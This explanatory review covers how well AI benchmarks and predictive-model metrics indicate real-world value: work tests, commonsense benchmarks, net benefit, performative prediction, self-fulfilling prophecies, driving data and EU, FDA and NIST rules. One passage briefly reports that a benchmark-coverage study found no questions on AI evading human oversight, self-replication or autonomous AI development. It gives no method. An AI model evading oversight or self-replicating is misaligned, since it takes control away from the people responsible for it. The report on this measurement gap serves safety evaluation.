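Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is a fail, because Epoch would reject or revise every one of these pieces of work if an employee submitted it. Models with the same average score can also differ in how much they are worth to an employer. If a model meets 90% of the requirements on each of ten tasks, somebody has to correct all ten. If it meets all the requirements on nine tasks and none on the tenth, the average is also 90%, but the employer can hand over nine tasks. This helps explain why benchmark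 scores can rise for years with little effect on a job and then affect it suddenly. Epoch has already seen an effect on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet they roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

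One reason for such a gap is that a combined index averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that, in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A buyer who needs a model for software work would choose differently from one who looks only at the overall index.

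Chance may also explain part of the gap. Suppose the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With a set as small as October's 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points, so a true gap of a few points would be hard to rule out. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, Epoch, so they are good evidence about which model Epoch should use but weaker evidence about which model a law firm should use.

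### Whether commonsense benchmarks predict other tasks

Comparisons with real work cover few models because people have to do the grading. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared more models by using only automatically graded tests. They ran 23 open models from six families on four popular common-sense benchmarks, such as WinoGrande, where the model works out who or what a pronoun refers to. They then checked whether the scores predicted results on eight other tasks that seem to need common sense.

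To see whether the predictions held for unfamiliar models, the researchers fitted them on five model families and tested them on the sixth. The table gives the best $R^2$ for accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Did commonsense scores help? |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone wrongly believes | Yes, $R^2$ of 0.48 |
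| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is possible | Yes, $R^2$ of 0.45 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | A little, $R^2$ of 0.24 |
| Implicature, Indirect Requests, TimeDial | Hints, requests and the timing of events | On one metric only |
| CEI, SARC7 | Emotions and sarcasm | No |

A buyer who used these benchmarks to pick a model would often have picked the wrong one. Among 23 models, a model's place in a commonsense ranking differed from its place in a task ranking by six on average. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had about one model in common. The relation is much looser than in image recognition, where rankings are stable.

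Benchmarks for a particular kind of common sense, such as social or physical, were no better at predicting tasks of the same kind. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to be conclusive. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks didn't predict better either, and mostly ranked the models as before. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, which changed the ranking and was worse at predicting False Beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.88.

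The study's eight tasks are themselves multiple-choice tests rather than real use, some with as few as 31 questions, and its models are much smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026. The study shows that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what else a model can do, a finding any buyer can use. It provides less evidence about how well a broad set of benchmarks predicts paid work.

### What the benchmarks leave out

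A score can't predict performance on something that no question covers. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a general-purpose model dangerous on a large scale. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) measured how well benchmarks cover this list by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, match 194,955 questions from six benchmark suites to it.

Caban reports that 61.6% of the coverage relevant to the rules concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance, which leaves about 7% for everything else. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help, the capabilities that matter most for keeping human control of advanced AI.

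Counting questions exaggerates the imbalance, because a single long task can reveal more than a thousand short questions do. *Bench-2-CoP* therefore also reports an average that weights all benchmarks equally, whatever their size. Caban goes too far by applying the zero to all public benchmarks, since the study covered only six suites. It didn't include RepliBench, a test of self-replication skills that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. The finding still means that regulators can't take a high score on the usual benchmarks as evidence about these dangers.

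Work benchmarks also omit some kinds of work, and their scores depend largely on which tasks their builders choose. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scored 12%. In the same month, the top scores were 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and 82% in Epoch's workplace test. An insurance company can't tell from any of these scores how much of its work a model could do.

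Buyers also have trouble telling which benchmarks are sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's latest reviews verified one benchmark and found three flawed. For four others, there wasn't enough information to decide.

### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap between answering test questions and delivering finished work narrowed a great deal in the year to November 2026. The 2.5% result from the launch of the Remote Labor Index and the 19% slowdown METR found were both measured with models that have since been replaced. Over periods of years, rising benchmark scores have been a fair sign that models can do more paid work.

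The gap matters more when a buyer compares models released around the same time, because their benchmark scores are close and small differences can come from contamination, faulty tests or the mix of subjects. The 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal index scores is a reason not to choose on the total alone. A buyer that compares both models on its own recent jobs should use jobs that were never on the web and record how long staff take to correct each result.

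Less has changed when the outcome depends on how people use the model. No newer trial here overturns the finding that chatbot users did no better than people with a search engine, and benchmarks still seldom measure what happens to users' own skills. More capable models may close this gap between test scores and users' results too, but a higher exam score isn't proof that they have.

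## When a score is enough to justify deployment

A good local test can show a hospital whether a sepsis model predicts well for its patients, but not whether using the model will improve their outcomes. Even an accurate model may not help, because staff may ignore the alerts, the treatment may not work, or doctors may already be treating the patients it flags.

Liu and colleagues argue that adopting a predictive model is a change of policy, and that organisations should judge it by its effect on people's lives. One of their examples, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, but an observational study suggested that it did little or nothing for them. Liu and colleagues also ask what else an organisation could do with its money. A model that picks the right pupils for 100 places in a support programme may do less good than paying for another 50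 places.

### Net benefit

Net benefit rates a model by the decisions it leads to. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. For $n$ people, it is

$$\text{NB}=\frac{\text{TP}}{n}-\frac{\text{FP}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP is the number of ill people the model flags, FP is the number of healthy people it flags, and $t$ is the lowest risk of illness at which a doctor would treat. The last fraction, $t/(1-t)$, converts false alarms into the same unit as true ones. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating an ill person and $H$ the harm of treating a healthy one. When a patient's risk is exactly $t$, the expected benefit and harm of treatment are equal, so $tB=(1-t)H$ and $H/B=t/(1-t)$. If $t$ is 10%, the doctor therefore considers a needless treatment one ninth as bad as a missed case.

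The earlier screening example had 16 true and 98 false alarms per 1,000 people. Its net benefit depends on the threshold:

$$\text{NB}_{10\%}=0.016-0.098\times\tfrac{1}{9}\approx +0.005 \qquad \text{NB}_{20\%}=0.016-0.098\times\tfrac{1}{4}\approx -0.009$$

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 10%, the alarms are worth as much as finding five ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms. At 20%, the clinic would do better without the alarms, even though the test is just as accurate. The break-even threshold is 14%, the share of alarms that are right, because alarms are worth acting on only if that share exceeds the threshold.

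A model also has to do better than treating everyone. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical test for men with a suspicious blood result, 10% of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. The test detects 40% of these cancers and is negative for 90% of the other men. The table applies the formula to these figures.

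| Risk at which a doctor would do a biopsy | Biopsy nobody | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy men who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0 | -0.125 | 0.018 |

A patient worried enough to want a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer does best to skip the test and have the biopsy.

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but at the usual 10% threshold its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating extensively on every woman. Among 894 women, ADNEX spared 296 with benign tumours the extensive operation but missed 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as nine needless operations, the net saving is 116 operations. Van Calster and colleagues found that, at every threshold from 5% to 40%, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on every woman or on none. They warn that poor calibration can push a model's net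 benefit below that of one of these simple strategies.

### Where the threshold comes from

The right threshold depends on how well the treatment works, which testing a model's predictions cannot reveal. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the added risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

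The benefit also has to be weighed against the burden of running the model. A net benefit of 0.005 is equivalent to finding one extra case per 200 people. If the model needs an invasive measurement from all 200, that benefit may not justify using it.

Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues compare deciding whether to use a model to picking one of two bus routes. They argue that a person in a hurry should take the route that is faster on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That makes sense for someone who has to choose immediately, but a hospital can usually wait and test more patients, and a wide interval is a reason to do so.

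*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, found that most studies do not report net benefit. In a large comparison that did report it, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score. For most published models in the field, the review found no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

### When predictions change the outcome

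Net benefit calculated from old records treats each person's outcome as fixed. But once people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes can change. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction. If $D(f)$ is the population that results from using model $f$, the error that matters after deployment is

$$R_{\text{after}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

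A held-out test estimates the error in the population that existed before anyone used $f$.

Suppose a bank charges riskier borrowers more interest, and higher interest makes default more likely. In one group of borrowers, 5% default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk. A model trained on old loans at the lowest rate predicts 5%. The bank raises its rates based on that prediction, and 7.5% default. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. The model is then calibrated, but twice as many borrowers default as at the lowest rate.

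Accuracy after deployment is a poor goal in itself. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

Lending can also change which policy is best. Lenders that compare policies on old records often find that fairness to a disadvantaged group costs them money. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this trade-off can disappear once borrowers return for another loan. Applicants who repay improve their credit scores and become better customers. If a borderline applicant would cost the lender less after getting a loan than after being rejected, a fairer policy can eventually be better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group. In calculations with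 US credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a little weight were worse for both than policies that gave it more.

That result used a measure of loss that counts only the loans the lender makes. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured accuracy over all applicants, the lender's score could improve because applicants had become less likely to repay. Someone who will almost certainly default is easier to classify than a borderline case.

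### How a harmful model can keep a good AUROC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond best to it.

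The following numbers are made up to show the effect on the AUROC. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy lengthens life only for those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Alive after six months, slow-growing tumours | Alive after six months, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

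The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC goes up. A centre that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that deployment had gone well.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the centre then retrained the model on the new records, the model would correctly predict 20%, and the centre would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

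van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it hasn't helped anyone, because either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect. A useful model should often become less accurate, like a dropout warning that looks wrong because an adviser helped the student stay.

Whether a change in AUROC is a good sign depends on who got treatment before and who gets it now.

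| Policy before the model | Policy with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat people at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat people at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat people likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat people likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |

The table holds only in a simplified setting, where one yes-or-no feature determines the prediction and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so they can't read the answer directly from the table. But it shows that people monitoring a model can't interpret a change in AUROC without knowing how treatment has changed.

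Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is better, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly selects which doctors have access to the model.

### Uses for which a good score is nearly enough

A postal service that wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes has an easier decision. The machine's reading can't change what the sender wrote, a correct reading is useful in itself, and a mistake causes a delay whose consequences are known. A test on a random sample of recent envelopes provides almost everything the service needs to know.

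Other uses need more evidence, depending on whether the action affects the outcome and whether anyone knows that the action helps.

| Use | Can acting on the prediction change the recorded outcome? | Does the action help? | Evidence needed besides a good local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading postcodes | No | Yes | The cost of errors |
| Pointing out possible fractures on X-rays | No, the bone is already broken or intact | Usually | Whether doctors notice more fractures, and how much time false alarms take |
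| Sepsis alerts | Yes | Only if treatment starts earlier than it otherwise would | A trial, or a gradual introduction with a comparison group |
| Deciding who stays in jail before trial | Yes, people in jail can't miss court in the usual way | Disputed | A trial, a comparison with judges and a way to appeal |

A trial of one model can reduce the evidence needed to deploy the next. If a trial has shown that a way of working with AI helps patients, a hospital that only replaces the software with a newer version can rely more on an accuracy test. A hospital that has only a good score can still draw a narrower conclusion, such as that a trial of a sepsis model's alerts is justified. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion when the evidence doesn't support every assumption.

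### The argument against predictive optimization

Decisions about people's futures usually differ greatly from the postcode case. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and studied eight influential ones in detail, including the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, a hiring tool, a lending model and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. They identify seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix.

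| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision | Setting high bail because of a predicted offence can make reoffending more likely |
| The recorded outcome isn't what people care about | A model predicts health costs when the hospital wants to know about illness |
| The training data don't match the place of use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so it recommends jail too often |
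| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic's first sepsis model did much worse than the company had reported |
| The model works less well for some groups | Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
| People adapt to the rule | A plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life gave patients less reason to look after their own kidneys |

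Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. The journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), argues that this kind of system fails "on its own terms". Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and they have the data to check whether their systems deliver them. This framing makes the argument harder to dismiss as a dislike of algorithms and gives developers a clear way to answer it.

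The evidence is stronger for some flaws than for others, and some of it is circumstantial because developers disclose so little. Wang and colleagues picked the eight cases for their impact, so the cases can't show how common the flaws are among all 47. Efficiency conflicts only partly with the right to challenge a decision. If 2% of people appeal, staff still save time on the other 98%, though people who don't know that an algorithm made a mistake are unlikely to appeal.

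The default also seems too strict for offers of help. Suppose 60 of every 100 people a tool flags will have the predicted outcome. If the action is a call from a student adviser, a college might call anyone with a risk of at least 5%. Together, the 40 unnecessary calls then outweigh the benefit of only about two correct ones, so the tool is clearly worthwhile if the calls help. If the action is jail, a court might require a risk of at least 90%. Each of the 40 people jailed needlessly then counts as much as nine correct decisions, so the tool does far more harm than good.

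### Comparing models with human judgment

One reply is that a judge without a risk tool also has to predict who will miss court, and nobody publishes the judge's error rate. It seems inconsistent to make developers prove that a tool is accurate and fair but to assume that judges are.

The alternative to a model is also rarely neutral. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without one. In US housing programmes, this often means ranking applicants by categories that reflect traditional ideas about who deserves help, a preference for local residents, and health needs, rather than research into which households benefit most.

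The evidence on bail doesn't generally favour either algorithms or judges. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggested that an algorithm could do much better than New York's judges, but in the Wisconsin trial the tool on its own did worse than the judge. The sensible response is to compare the available options where people will use them, including helping everyone or making no prediction.

Holding judges to the same test doesn't remove every objection to a model. A defendant can argue with a judge in court but may never have seen the data behind a model's score. A fault in widely sold software also affects clients in every office that uses it, while one caseworker's bad habit affects only that caseworker's clients. A model that is slightly more accurate than the average caseworker could still be the worse choice if nobody can find and correct its errors.

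### What automated driving shows about data from real use

Evidence from real use can also mislead. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* against ranking AI systems with data that companies collected to satisfy regulators. Their example is automated driving in the United States, where three kinds of data are public.

Companies testing automated cars on California's public roads have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving, for example because the test driver takes over. The ratio of the two is a poor basis for ranking companies. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city centre. Telling drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will also raise the number of disengagements, though it may reduce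 crashes. The reports also left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states. California's motor vehicle department describes them as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies, and the state has since adopted broader reporting rules.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. The reports help it spot dangerous faults, but they don't include the number of miles driven, which is needed to compare crash rates. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles. Some crashes also appear in more than one report, some details are unverified, and a company whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes than a company whose cars don't.

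**Comparisons adjusted for mileage.** The robotaxi company Waymo has compared its crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers. One of its early studies covered 7.14 million miles with no human driver. Lin and colleagues consider this kind of comparison stronger evidence than the other two kinds, but its value depends on whether it is fair. The human drivers should face similar roads, weather and traffic, and the same kinds of crash should count for both. If the company counts every scrape and human drivers report only serious collisions, the company will look worse than it is. It will look better than it is if it avoids bad weather and the human figures include it.

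Fatal crashes are too rare to measure in a study of 7.14 million miles. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. They would then average 0.07 fatal crashes over the distance studied. A fleet that was no safer would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash, so a fleet would need to drive roughly that far without one to show convincingly that it was safer. A smaller study can measure minor crashes, but a reader then has to assume that fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths.

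Only the company has all the mileage and sensor data needed for a good comparison, and it has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues want companies to publish their methods and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible, but they don't dismiss company studies. They also propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators write down, before they interpret the data, what they will count, over how many miles, in which conditions and compared with whom. The same practice would help a hospital evaluating sepsis alerts, which could specify patient hours instead of miles.

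### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements on test data. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs.

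These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed the deadline for systems listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, have until August 2028. The data requirements for the listed systems haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes mostly buy time and leave the law's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

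In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers have to meet its requirements before they sell a device, often by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's guiding principles from 2021 and 2023 cover a product's whole life. They call for monitoring after release, and they let a manufacturer describe planned updates in advance so that it doesn't need a new approval for each one.

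In the preprint of their paper on self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) object that this monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance, and they make the same criticism of the European Medicines Agency. In the radiotherapy example, a manufacturer that monitored the AUROC would have reported an improvement while more patients died. Rules that also required it to report who received treatment and how long they lived would have been much more likely to expose the harm.

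NIST doesn't regulate AI, so its guidance on measurement is voluntary. An evaluator who applies its February 2026 report on language-model benchmarks would state whether a score measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and give the margin of error for that measure.

| Source of the requirement | Who has to provide evidence | What they have to show | Do they have to show that using the system improves outcomes? |
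|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider of a high-risk system | Suitable data, appropriate accuracy and stated metrics | No |
| FDA rules for medical devices | The manufacturer | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device | Sometimes, depending on the device and its claims |
| NIST's 2026 report on benchmarks | Nobody, since it is voluntary | What a score estimates and how uncertain it is | No |

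A provider could meet Article 15's requirement to state accuracy by truthfully reporting 89.8% for the screening test, even though its alarms do more harm than good at a clinic that acts when a patient's risk reaches 20%. The provider can't know every buyer's threshold, staffing or usual treatment, so buyers have to do some of the evaluation themselves. A hospital or public agency can ask how many true and false alarms the test gives at several thresholds, calculate the net benefit for its own population, and make the purchase conditional on a trial if acting on the predictions could change the outcomes.
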